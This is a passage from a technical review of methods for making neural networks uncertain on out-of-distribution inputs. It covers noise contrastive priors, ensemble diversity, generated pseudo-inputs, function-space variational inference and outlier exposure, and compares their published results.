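The penalty applies to the distribution of $\mu(\tilde x)$, which represents epistemic uncertainty, so the network cannot reduce it by predicting noisier outcomes. The prior comes first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual order in variational inference. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the network's distribution has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 47 nats, compared with 1.8 in the usual order. Hafner and colleagues nevertheless saw no significant difference between the two directions in preliminary experiments.

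Each term in the penalty concerns a single input, so the penalty stays finite as long as the variance at each input is not zero. This avoids the infinite divergences of the functional methods. However, the penalty contains no covariance between inputs, so it can make a function uncertain but does not make it smooth or periodic.

Noise inputs of this kind often fall among the training data. If a feature has a standard normal distribution and the added noise has a variance of 0.1, 94% of the noise inputs lie within two standard deviations of the feature's mean, compared with 95% of the training inputs. The penalty widens the posterior in this region, where the training data should make it narrower.

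Larger noise would reach inputs further from the training data, but no amount of sampling can cover an unbounded input space. Hafner and colleagues therefore proposed that training the model to have high uncertainty near the boundary of the training distribution is enough, because high uncertainty will then spread to all other OOD inputs. Much of the later work depends on this boundary hypothesis.

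### Active learning on a sine curve and on flight delays

Hafner and colleagues mainly tested active learning, where poor uncertainty estimates also lead to a poor choice of training data. They selected each new point with probability proportional to (1 + r)², where r is the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance.

In the one-dimensional test, the outcomes followed a noisy sine curve, and the models could obtain labels only in two bands of the input range. They started with 10 labels and added one every 1,000 epochs. On the points without visible labels, a plain network ended with an average NLL of $1.3\times10^8$ and a prediction error of 1.46, while Bayes by Backprop ended with 10.3 and 0.75. Adding the noise contrastive prior improved both scores, as did a simpler variant without uncertain weights, in which the network learns to classify training inputs as in-distribution and noise inputs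 as OOD.

On the sine curve, Bayes by Backprop with the new prior did consistently well only when the noise variance was at least 0.3. If uncertainty spread easily from the boundary, smaller noise should have been enough. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because it comes from five runs per setting on one toy problem.

The flight data have eight features, 700,000 training flights and 100,000 test flights from a later period. The models started with 10 labels and received 10 more at a time. Bayes by Backprop had a similar NLL on the labelled flights with and without the new prior. On the later flights, its NLL diverged without the prior and was much better with it. A comparison on the training data would not have shown this difference.

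Hafner and colleagues repeated this test with noise variances from 0.1 to 1.0. The new prior reduced the prediction error at every setting and gave the best NLL at all variances below 0.6. They call the method robust to the choice of noise, which is fair for the flight data. The two experiments suggest that the right amount of noise depends on the problem.

The advantage disappeared when training used labels for all 700,000 flights. The NLL was 4.38 with or without the new prior, and the prediction error was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without it. Both versions beat the best earlier result, an NLL of 4.89, so noise inputs do not explain that improvement. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when so much similar data is available.

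### Disagreement across the whole input space

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, did not rely on the boundary hypothesis. They sampled noise inputs uniformly from the whole (bounded) input space and rewarded an ensemble for disagreeing there. With $M$ networks that predict means $\mu_m(x)$, their method, MOD, minimises

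$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{NLL}_m\;-\;\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{uniform}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_m\,\mu_m(x)\big].$$

The reward is meant to prevent "uncertainty collapse", in which a small ensemble happens to agree far from the data. Unlike a noise contrastive prior, it has no target width. Restricting outputs to a fixed range keeps the reward finite, but with four networks and outputs between 0 and 1, it is largest when two networks output 0 and two output 1. The weight $\gamma$ has to be set to prevent such extremes. In a one-dimensional example, $\gamma=3$ worked well, while $\gamma=10$ made the ensemble too uncertain everywhere. Jain and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by NLL on validation data.

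They justify uniform sampling by proving that, among all distributions $Q$ on a finite input space, the uniform one minimises the worst-case divergence $\max_P\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ from a future input distribution $P$. The worst $P$ for the uniform distribution puts all its probability on one of the $N$ inputs, which gives a divergence of $\log N$. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, so its worst case is larger.

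The worst case in the theorem, $\log N$, can still be large. Jain and colleagues' main test used DNA sequences of eight bases. There are about 32,000 of these, so the worst case is 10.4 nats. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel, the worst case is about 17,000 nats.

The DNA task was to predict how strongly each of 38 proteins binds to a sequence. It suits uniform sampling unusually well because every random string of eight bases is a possible sequence. Each ensemble had four networks and 300 training sequences. The OOD set was either the 10% of sequences with the strongest binding or those with more than 80% G and C bases. The table gives the average NLL and includes two controls. Negative correlation is an older method that discourages ensemble members from making similar errors on the training data, and MOD-in applies the MOD reward to the training inputs.

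| Method | Strong binding, in-distribution | Strong binding, OOD | High G and C, in-distribution | High G and C, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.427 | 0.749 | −0.565 | −0.694 |
| Negative correlation | −0.431 | 0.736 | −0.570 | −0.681 |
| MOD-in | −0.432 | 0.733 | −0.571 | −0.695 |
| MOD | −0.431 | 0.715 | −0.573 | −0.701 |

On strongly binding sequences, MOD beat the plain ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins. About half of the average improvement also appeared with MOD-in, so at most half can be due to the location of the noise inputs. The sequences rich in G and C were easier to predict than the in-distribution ones, so they were a poor test of overconfidence. In a search that used the uncertainty to find strongly binding sequences, MOD came closer to the optimum than the plain ensemble for 26 proteins.

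On nine tabular data sets, Jain and colleagues withheld the rows with the highest 5% of outcomes. MOD had a better in-distribution NLL than the plain ensemble on all nine and a better OOD NLL on six. The largest change was on the Boston housing data, from 1.59 to 0.57, although the results varied widely between runs. MOD had a better OOD NLL than MOD-in on five data sets and a worse one on four.

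A row with an unusually high outcome may have ordinary features. These tests therefore check whether an ensemble handles unfamiliar outcomes, not whether it is uncertain at the distant inputs that make up most of a uniform sample.

### Noise in high dimensions

With thousands of features, adding noise produces inputs that are all at nearly the same distance from the original data points. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each with mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $2\sigma^4$. The length is therefore close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of about $0.7\sigma$. A small colour photograph has $d=3{,}072$ values, so its noise inputs typically lie within about 1% of $55\sigma$ from the original image.

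The direction of the noise is a greater problem. Brightening a photograph moves all 3,072 values together, but noise drawn independently for each value typically moves the image by only $\sigma$ in that direction, about 1/55 of the noise's total length, so the result is the same photograph with grain on it. A network can keep the penalty low by detecting the grain, without learning anything about unfamiliar photographs.

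Uniform random pixels do not look like photographs either. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, splits into 512 pairs of neighbours. In an ordinary photograph, at least half of these pairs differ in brightness by less than 0.1. If the pixels are independent and uniform, each pair does so with probability 0.19, and the probability that at least half of them do is below $10^{-53}$.

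In experiments, training on noise has improved OOD detection less than training on real images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained image classifiers to give every class the same probability on inputs from outside the training set. When these inputs were training images distorted by noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before. With a large and varied collection of real images instead, the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on OOD data sets that it had not seen in training. *RODEO* (2025) compared Gaussian noise with ImageNet photographs for the same purpose. The photographs gave better detection on all nine data sets, scoring 87.3 on CIFAR-10 against 64.4 for noise. On CT scans of heads, however, the photographs scored only 61.8 and noise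 59.0, so real images also need some relation to the task.

Jain and colleagues did get an improvement from MOD on images. They trained ensembles to estimate age from 2,000 photographs of men and held out the oldest 10% of people as the OOD set. The OOD NLL fell from 1.31 for a plain ensemble to 1.13 for MOD, but the negative correlation method, which uses only the training images, reached 1.17. With 20 runs per method, the difference of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.06, if the runs are independent, so the result gives little reason to think that uniform noise caused the improvement.

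Random images can still help if a network is trained on them before the real data. *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024) reports that this lowers the network's initially high confidence to chance level. The network is then better calibrated throughout later training and less confident on OOD inputs. The noise does not need to resemble the inputs that the network will encounter, because its role is to correct the network's initial confidence.

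### Whether uncertainty spreads from the boundary

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed the boundary hypothesis in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They trained a classifier on two clusters in a plane and penalised confidence at 100 other points. When these points came from a square running from −50 to 50 on both axes, the classifier remained overconfident near the clusters. When they came from a square running from −20 to 20, it was confident at the clusters and nowhere else in the larger square. The points were about six times as dense in the smaller square.

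In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with penalty points close to the edge of each cluster. The classifier was highly confident at many points far from the clusters. They attribute this to the logits of ReLU networks, which are linear functions of distance far enough along any ray.

Suppose the difference between the logits of two classes is $at+b$ at distance $t$, and the penalty makes it zero at $t=10$. If the slope $a$ is 0.2, the difference at $t=50$ is 8, which means 99.97% confidence. A second penalty point at $t=20$ would force the slope to zero as well, provided the logits are already linear there. This may explain the conflicting results, because Lee and colleagues' points filled a broad region around the clusters, while Vernekar and colleagues' formed a thin edge.

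The hypothesis is more plausible for regression. In Hafner and colleagues' Bayesian network, the last-layer features also become linear far from the data, so the variance of their weighted sum usually grows with the square of the distance, and uncertainty increases without further noise inputs. No similar effect makes uncertainty increase in a gap between clusters of data.

For classification, Vernekar and colleagues recommend an extra "reject" class for the OOD points, and in their experiment this worked even far from the clusters. They could not prove that it always would. *ContraMap* (2026), a method for robots that map their surroundings, trains such a class on noise spread evenly over the input space. With noise density $n_0$, data density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and mixing weights $\alpha$, the ideal classifier gives the noise class a probability of

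$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{noise}}\,n_0}{\alpha_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\alpha_{\text{noise}}\,n_0}.$$

This rises as the data become sparser, but the formula describes the result of training only where noise inputs fall. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) instead obtains guarantees far from the data by explicitly modelling the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs.

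On images, the evidence for spreading is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on house numbers. Its AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.999 for house numbers but fell from 0.407 to 0.348 for photographs from the LSUN scene data set. Hendrycks and colleagues found that giving difficult outliers extra weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise. But *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trained on synthetic images near the boundary and outperformed all the compared methods on distant OOD images. The boundary hypothesis predicts this result, although distant images in such benchmarks are still far more like the training data than random pixels are.

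### Generated pseudo-inputs

Instead of assuming that random noise lands in useful places, a trainer can move it there. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, did this in four steps:

1. Estimate the density of the training inputs, for example with a mixture of Gaussians.
2. Draw starting points from the data distribution.
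3. Move each point in the direction in which the density falls fastest, for up to five steps in the regression experiments.
4. At the resulting pseudo-inputs, penalise the divergence between the network's predicted distribution for the precision of the outcome and a fixed prior.

They train the network's mean prediction before applying the penalty, so the penalty cannot distort it. They had found that noise contrastive priors harm mean predictions. In their 24 regression tests, half of which used gap splits, these priors never gave the lowest prediction error.

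Segonne and colleagues also tested the boundary hypothesis directly. They measured how far the predicted uncertainty remained from the prior at OOD inputs, where lower is better:

| Pseudo-inputs | Power plant data | White wine data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
| Near the boundary | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Far from the data | 0.023 | 0.941 |

The distant inputs were training inputs with noise of standard deviation 15 added to their standardised features. Both distant inputs and inputs near the boundary worked on the power plant data, which have four features, but only those near the boundary worked on the wine data, which have eleven. If the OOD inputs came from gap splits, they lay between training rows, so the table shows that training on distant noise may fail to produce high uncertainty in a nearby gap. It does not show that training for high uncertainty near the boundary also raises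 uncertainty at distant inputs.

The case for the generator is weaker than the case for keeping the pseudo-inputs close to the data. Segonne and colleagues say that, by ELBO, better placement beat plain Gaussian noise on eight of twelve data sets, but that count includes a version of the generator with no density steps. The full generator was best on five data sets, the version without density steps on three and Gaussian noise on four. On the yacht data, the ELBO was −17.6 with generated inputs, −0.5 with Gaussian noise and 1.0 with no pseudo-inputs.

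Predictions did not improve overall either. The full method had the best test log-likelihood in 2 of the 24 regression tests, compared with 5 for the same network without pseudo-inputs. Segonne and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for safer uncertainty estimates.

For images, they generated the pseudo-inputs in the low-dimensional internal code of an image generator, which avoids the problem of random pixels. Many detection methods similarly use a classifier's internal features. But *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that if those features do not separate normal from abnormal images, artificial outliers may overlap with normal ones or fall in irrelevant regions.

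Researchers still disagree on how far artificial outliers should lie from the training data. *BOOD* (2025) changes the features of a training image until the predicted class changes, continues for a few more steps, and decodes the result into an image. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, instead assume that the outliers should lie as far from the data as possible. They mix training images with fractals, blend the features of the results, and sample where the density of the blends is lowest. They also report better detection. Since the two methods differ in much more than distance, their results do not show which distance is better.

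*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) adds artificial observations with varied outcomes to the training data. It requires their distribution to cover the whole region of interest, so it does not rely on uncertainty spreading into uncovered areas. In a two-dimensional test, the real data formed a ring around an empty disc, and 50 artificial observations were enough to produce high epistemic uncertainty inside the disc. Covering eight features with the same number of points per axis would take $50^4$, or about six million, observations.

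## Noise images against a related data set in image classification

Noise inputs work poorly for photographs mainly because they do not look like photographs. A trainer can avoid this by taking the context points from an auxiliary data set, a collection of real images that resemble the training images but show other things. The auxiliary set needs no labels. Several papers have compared auxiliary data sets with noise images, and most found that real images make a network better at telling familiar data sets from unfamiliar ones. It is harder to establish how far that improvement extends beyond the data sets tested.

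### A function-space penalty for image classifiers

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* made one of these comparisons. Its method, FSVI, is the one from the earlier tabular tests whose prior comes from weights. Like Cinquin and Bamler's later method, it computes the penalty from a linear approximation of the network in its weights. If the weights are Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, the outputs at a set of context points $X$ have mean $f(X;m)$ and covariance $J(X)\,S\,J(X)^\top$, where $J$ again measures how the output changes with each weight. The prior over the weights gives a second Gaussian in the same way, and the divergence between the two Gaussians has an exact formula. To save computation, FSVI applies the formula only to the last layer and represents the other layers by a single random draw. It still uses the original network to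 make predictions.

The full divergence is a supremum over all finite sets of inputs. FSVI draws $S$ random sets $X_1,\dots,X_S$ from the context distribution at each training step and keeps the largest divergence:

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,S}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^{X_i})\,\|\,p(f^{X_i})\big).$$

The paper calls this estimate crude, and its appendix describes drawing only one set per step, which leaves nothing to maximise over. With one set or several, the penalty applies only at points drawn from the context distribution. Under the prior, predictions at those points are very uncertain.

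### Single-colour images and related data sets

Each noise image in this comparison is a single colour, with one value for each colour channel drawn from the pooled pixels of all training images. The alternative is a related data set. For networks trained on FashionMNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, this was KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 other kinds of object.

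| Method | FashionMNIST: ECE | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, Not-MNIST | CIFAR-10: ECE | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.037 | 0.870 | 0.749 | 0.043 | 0.947 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.038 | 0.931 | 0.889 | 0.040 | 0.921 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.892 | 0.832 | 0.019 | 0.980 |
| FSVI, single-colour images | 0.012 | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.034 | 0.948 |
| FSVI, related data set | 0.010 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.026 | 0.981 |
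| FSVI ensemble, single-colour images | 0.020 | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.013 | 0.992 |

On FashionMNIST, the two context distributions gave almost the same ECE, but KMNIST raised the AUROC on MNIST digits from 0.962 to 0.998. On CIFAR-10, FSVI detected house numbers no better than an ordinary network when the context distribution was single-colour images, but it matched a deep ensemble when the context distribution was CIFAR-100.

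It is not surprising that single-colour images did so little for photographs. A network can recognise them by their lack of edges, and house numbers have plenty of edges. The apparent benefit on FashionMNIST is harder to explain. Half of the context points in that experiment were training images, so the single-colour images made up only the other half. Mean-field inference, which uses no context points, also beat the ordinary network there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging over weights, or from the penalty at the training images. (For CIFAR-10, the paper gives the shares as 100% training images and 50% single-colour images, which cannot both be right.)

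Ensembling may also make up for an uninformative context distribution. In the last row of the table, an ensemble of FSVI networks trained with single-colour images reached an AUROC of 0.992 on house numbers, higher than a single FSVI network trained with CIFAR-100. The ensemble needed no auxiliary data, but it required several training runs.

### Three methods crossed with three context distributions

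Cinquin and Bamler varied the method and the context distribution separately. They trained their own method with the regularised divergence, Sun and colleagues' method and FSVI on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, each with three kinds of context points:

- *Random*: half of the points are training images. In the other half, each pixel value is uniform over a range twice as wide as that of the data.
- *Random pixel*: each pixel takes the value that a randomly chosen image from the training batch has at the same position.
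- *KMNIST*: all points are Japanese characters.

About half the pixels of a uniform noise image (some 390 of 784) have values that no real image can have. Random-pixel images are less extreme because they keep the blank border of a typical clothing picture, but they lose the relation between neighbouring pixels. Cinquin and Bamler attribute the random-pixel distribution to the FSVI paper, although the images in that paper had a single colour.

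OOD detection was measured by accuracy instead of AUROC, at the best single threshold on predictive entropy. The OOD images were MNIST digits for networks trained on FashionMNIST, and FashionMNIST clothing for networks trained on MNIST.

| Training set | Context points | Regularised divergence: OOD accuracy | ECE | Sun and colleagues' method: OOD accuracy | ECE | FSVI: OOD accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
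| FashionMNIST | Random | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.925 | 0.027 | 0.802 | 0.022 |
| FashionMNIST | Random pixel | 0.867 | 0.022 | 0.842 | 0.018 | 0.800 | 0.018 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.997 | 0.042 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.779 | 0.021 |
| MNIST | Random | 0.921 | 0.002 | 0.894 | 0.064 | 0.887 | 0.007 |
| MNIST | Random pixel | 0.868 | 0.004 | 0.863 | 0.003 | 0.861 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 0.980 | 0.006 | 0.891 | 0.073 | 0.893 | 0.006 |

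On FashionMNIST, the ranking of the two methods depended on the choice of context points. With random context points, Sun and colleagues' method scored 0.925 and the regularised divergence scored 0.853. With KMNIST context points, the regularised divergence scored higher, at 0.997 to 0.975.

However, using KMNIST with the regularised divergence on FashionMNIST raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.042 and lowered the test log-likelihood from −0.260 to −0.294. With Sun and colleagues' method, log-likelihood worsened as OOD detection improved, from −0.293 for random pixel to −0.300 for random and −0.311 for KMNIST. Developers often choose such settings by log-likelihood on held-out training data, as was done in the FSVI paper. If the validation scores resembled these test scores, developers using this procedure would reject KMNIST for both methods and so discard the best detectors in the table.

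Function-space methods with noise context points did not always have higher OOD accuracy than mean-field inference, which uses no context points. On MNIST, mean-field inference scored 0.928, slightly above the 0.921 of the regularised divergence with noise points. On FashionMNIST it scored 0.805, which was no worse than FSVI but worse than the other two function-space methods.

Oddly, FSVI gained nothing from KMNIST on FashionMNIST (0.779 against 0.802), although its own paper reported a large gain for the same three data sets. The use of different metrics cannot explain this, because an AUROC of 0.998 implies a best-threshold accuracy of at least 0.968 if the familiar and unfamiliar sets have equal size. Cinquin and Bamler wrote their own version of FSVI from the published description, used a different network and tuned the scale of the prior by validation log-likelihood. The ECE of their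 version hardly changed between context distributions, so the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect. A related data set can help only if the prior specifies high uncertainty there and the penalty is strong enough to enforce it.

### Overlap between the auxiliary data and the test data

KMNIST and MNIST both consist of white handwritten strokes on a black background. A network that has learned to be uncertain about the first will probably be uncertain about the second, without having learned much about unfamiliar images in general. The near-perfect scores on MNIST may therefore partly reflect training on images similar to the test images. This is a milder version of Valdenegro-Toro's example of a detector trained to recognise one OOD data set.

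*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* defends its use of KMNIST and CIFAR-100 on the grounds that both differ from the data sets in the OOD tests and still improve detection. This argument is more convincing for CIFAR-10, because the photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in CIFAR-100 have little in common with house numbers. For FashionMNIST, the argument needs more support than the fact that the data sets have different names.

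The published results allow a partial check, because the same FashionMNIST networks were tested on both MNIST and Not-MNIST. Not-MNIST contains printed letters in many typefaces, some heavy or decorative, so it resembles KMNIST less than MNIST does. Replacing single-colour images with KMNIST closed 95% of the gap to a perfect AUROC on MNIST, but only 45% on Not-MNIST. This difference would be expected if resemblance accounts for some of the benefit.

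When Cinquin and Bamler trained networks on MNIST, the context points were Japanese characters from KMNIST, which barely resembled the test images of clothing. With the regularised divergence, moving from random points to KMNIST still reduced the share of errors from 7.9% to 2.0%. For networks trained on clothing and tested on digits, the share fell from 14.7% to 0.3%. So the benefit was larger where the context points resembled the test images, but it did not depend entirely on that resemblance. The two cases also differ in training set, and Sun and colleagues' method gained nothing from KMNIST when trained on MNIST. Its accuracy at classifying the digits fell from 97.6% to 94.3%, perhaps because the characters were too similar to the digits, for which its predictions were meant to be confident.

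A better test of the objection would keep the training set and method fixed, train a network with each of several auxiliary data sets, and test each network on the auxiliary data sets it was not trained with. This would show how quickly detection gets worse as the test images become less like the context points. The test would also need unfamiliar images that are closer to the training set than the context points are, since a detector is most likely to miss those.

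### Corrupted training images as context points

A trainer can also avoid the objection by not using an auxiliary data set. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, tried this with a later method that has an empirical prior, meaning a prior over the weights that depends on data. The method treats the context points $C$ as if someone had already observed a logit of zero for every class there. Bayes' rule turns these imaginary observations into a distribution over the weights, which then serves as the prior for learning from the real training data. The resulting penalty is

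$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_k f_k(C)^\top K^{-1}f_k(C)+\frac{\tau_w}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad K=h(C)\,h(C)^\top+I.$$

Here $f_k(C)$ contains the logits for class $k$ at the context points, and $\tau_f$ and $\tau_w$ set the strength of the two parts. The features $h$ come from a pretrained network or, if there is none, from a randomly initialised one. Equal logits mean equal probabilities, so the penalty favours maximum entropy at the context points.

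The matrix $K$ links context points with similar features. Suppose two images have identical features with a squared length of 10. If both have a logit of 1 for some class, the quadratic term $f_k^\top K^{-1}f_k$ is 0.10. If one has a logit of 1 and the other −1, the term is 2. The penalty is therefore much smaller when the network gives similar images similar logits than when it gives them different ones.

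Unlike FSVI, the method effectively trains a single network, so it has no epistemic uncertainty, even on images outside its training data. High entropy is still useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it does not indicate whether more data would help.

Rudner and colleagues compared three kinds of context points. The first row below is an ordinary network without the function-space penalty.

| Context points | FashionMNIST: ECE | AUROC, MNIST | CIFAR-10: ECE | AUROC, SVHN |
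|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.949 | 0.030 | 0.930 |
| Training images | 0.042 | 0.976 | 0.017 | 0.921 |
| Corrupted training images | 0.041 | 0.977 | 0.014 | 0.999 |
| KMNIST or CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10, blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted training images gave slightly better detection than CIFAR-100. On FashionMNIST, corrupting the images made almost no difference, and only KMNIST brought the AUROC close to 1. More than half of the gain on FashionMNIST came from applying the penalty at the unaltered training images, which supports the suspicion that single-colour images contributed little in the FSVI experiment.

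Another setting probably caused the lower ECE with KMNIST. In a separate experiment on the number of context points, the same method with 128 points per step had an AUROC of 0.999 on FashionMNIST but an ECE of 0.042, the same as with training images. The corrupted images still have a correct class, so a network that has learned to be uncertain about them may be too uncertain about mildly blurred photographs that it could classify correctly. The comparison of context points covered only ordinary images and OOD detection, so it would not have revealed this problem.

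The paper's text gives KMNIST as the source of the test images for FashionMNIST, but its table gives MNIST. This inconsistency bears directly on the overlap objection because the context points also came from KMNIST. If the text is right, the score of 0.999 measures detection of the same data set that the penalty used.

Further results suggest that most of the ability to detect house numbers came from the context points rather than the training data. With only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the AUROC was 0.662 for an ordinary network and 0.959 for one trained with the penalty, although the latter classified just 78.3% of ordinary test images correctly. With half of the images, the AUROCs were 0.859 and 0.999. The penalty is therefore most valuable when training data are scarce and auxiliary images are plentiful.

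Pretraining is another way to use auxiliary data. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.963 without the penalty and 0.989 with it. Pretraining alone gave about half the improvement that the penalty gave a network trained from scratch.

### Outlier exposure

The simplest way to use an auxiliary data set needs no prior at all. It is outlier exposure, the method with which Hendrycks and colleagues got better detection from real images than from noise. For a classifier with $C$ classes, the loss is

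$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{training}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')\Big].$$

With ten classes, the second expectation is smallest, at 2.30 nats, when every class has a probability of 0.1. It is 4.15 nats when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. The loss treats each auxiliary image separately, so it has nothing like the matrix $K$.

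Outlier exposure can also be used with models other than classifiers. Some generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues used outlier exposure to reduce this problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a general form of the objective in which the second term can be any loss suited to the model. It also notes that someone has to scrape, curate or download data unlike the training data.

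Hendrycks and colleagues averaged their results over several OOD data sets, so the overlap objection applies less to their evidence than to evidence from a single pair such as KMNIST and MNIST. But a larger and more varied auxiliary collection is more likely to include images like those in the tests.

### Giving a Bayesian network out-of-distribution data

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, argued that outlier exposure had beaten Bayesian networks at OOD detection because it used auxiliary data and they did not. They tested this by adding auxiliary images to the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that represents the data. Four versions differ in how they label those images:

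1. *Extra class.* All auxiliary images belong to one additional class, like the "reject" class that Vernekar and colleagues recommended. The network then solves an ordinary classification problem with $C+1$ classes.
2. *Soft labels.* Every label is a vector of probabilities. Auxiliary images have the uniform vector, and a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such vectors, provides the likelihood.
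3. *Mixed labels.* Training images keep their ordinary labels, and only auxiliary images have soft ones. This avoids a numerical problem, because the Dirichlet likelihood involves the logarithm of each label entry and most entries of an ordinary label are zero.
4. *Outlier exposure as a likelihood.* Each auxiliary image appears $C$ times, once with every possible label. The log-likelihood of these copies equals the outlier exposure term, apart from its sign and a constant factor.

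Kristiadi and colleagues consider the extra class the cleanest of the four from a Bayesian point of view. The fourth reproduces the desired loss, but only by treating each image as if it had been observed with every label.

They combined each version with simple posterior approximations, including a Laplace approximation that treats all weights as independent. The auxiliary images were either ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels or "smooth noise", made by shuffling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and rescaling its contrast. The table gives FPR95, averaged over six OOD test sets. FPR95 is the rate of one kind of detection error, in percent, when the threshold keeps the other kind at 5%, so lower is better.

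| Method | CIFAR-10: no auxiliary images | Smooth noise | ImageNet | CIFAR-100: no auxiliary images | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, outlier exposure | 52.4 | 31.0 | 22.8 | 81.0 | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| Laplace, extra class | 53.6 | 26.4 | 20.1 | 81.3 | 64.5 | 47.4 |
| Laplace, soft labels | 53.6 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.9 |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 53.6 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 81.3 | 61.0 | 52.5 |
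| Laplace, outlier exposure likelihood | 53.6 | 35.3 | 23.3 | 81.3 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

The results support the hypothesis. Without auxiliary images, the Laplace approximation was no better than a single network. With ImageNet as the auxiliary data, most of the Bayesian versions performed about as well as outlier exposure, and adding an extra class worked better. Auxiliary images also helped a deep ensemble, whose FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 32.3 to 17.0 with an extra class.

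Smooth noise did better than the earlier experiments with noise images would suggest. Leaving aside soft labels, it achieved between 60% and 81% of ImageNet's improvement on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 91% on CIFAR-100. Blurring probably matters a lot, because it makes neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. But the six test sets included synthetic images such as uniform noise, so an average over them may overstate how well a network trained on noise performs. Real images had a larger advantage for networks trained on house numbers, where the extra class reduced FPR95 from 17.1 to 10.5 with smooth noise and to 1.5 with ImageNet.

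The effect of auxiliary images on in-distribution calibration varied. With ImageNet images as the auxiliary data, outlier exposure raised the ECE of a single CIFAR-10 network from 0.100 to 0.132. The Laplace approximation's ECE was 0.075 without auxiliary images, 0.066 with an extra class and 0.088 with the outlier exposure likelihood. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the version with the extra class was less well calibrated than the others. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that corruption makes an image look more like the auxiliary data, so probability moves to the extra class even though the correct class is one of the original ten.

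They see the main advantage of the Bayesian versions in regions the auxiliary data do not cover. In a two-dimensional example, they drew the auxiliary points from a square from −6 to 6 on both axes. Outlier exposure gave sensible confidence near the training data but was overconfident far outside the square, much as Vernekar and colleagues had found for a thin edge of penalty points. The Bayesian versions were less overconfident there because the spread of the weights makes the logits more variable as distance increases.

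### Medical images without an obvious related data set

KMNIST and CIFAR-100 were convenient because other researchers had already put them in the right format. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to find suitable auxiliary data for specialised problems such as medical analysis. The weak results of *RODEO* on head scans suggest that general photographs may not be enough.

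FSVI's own medical test had no related data set of this kind. The appendix gives the single-colour recipe for image tasks in general and names no auxiliary data set for this test. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* trained networks to detect sight-threatening diabetic eye disease from retina scans of patients in the United States, then tested them on scans from India made with different equipment. The test imitates a clinic that refers the most uncertain cases to an expert and relies on the network for the rest. The AUROC here measures how well the network separates diseased from healthier eyes among the cases not referred.

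| Method | US, no referral | US, 70% referred | India, no referral | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.554 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.674 |
| FSVI | 0.885 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.772 |

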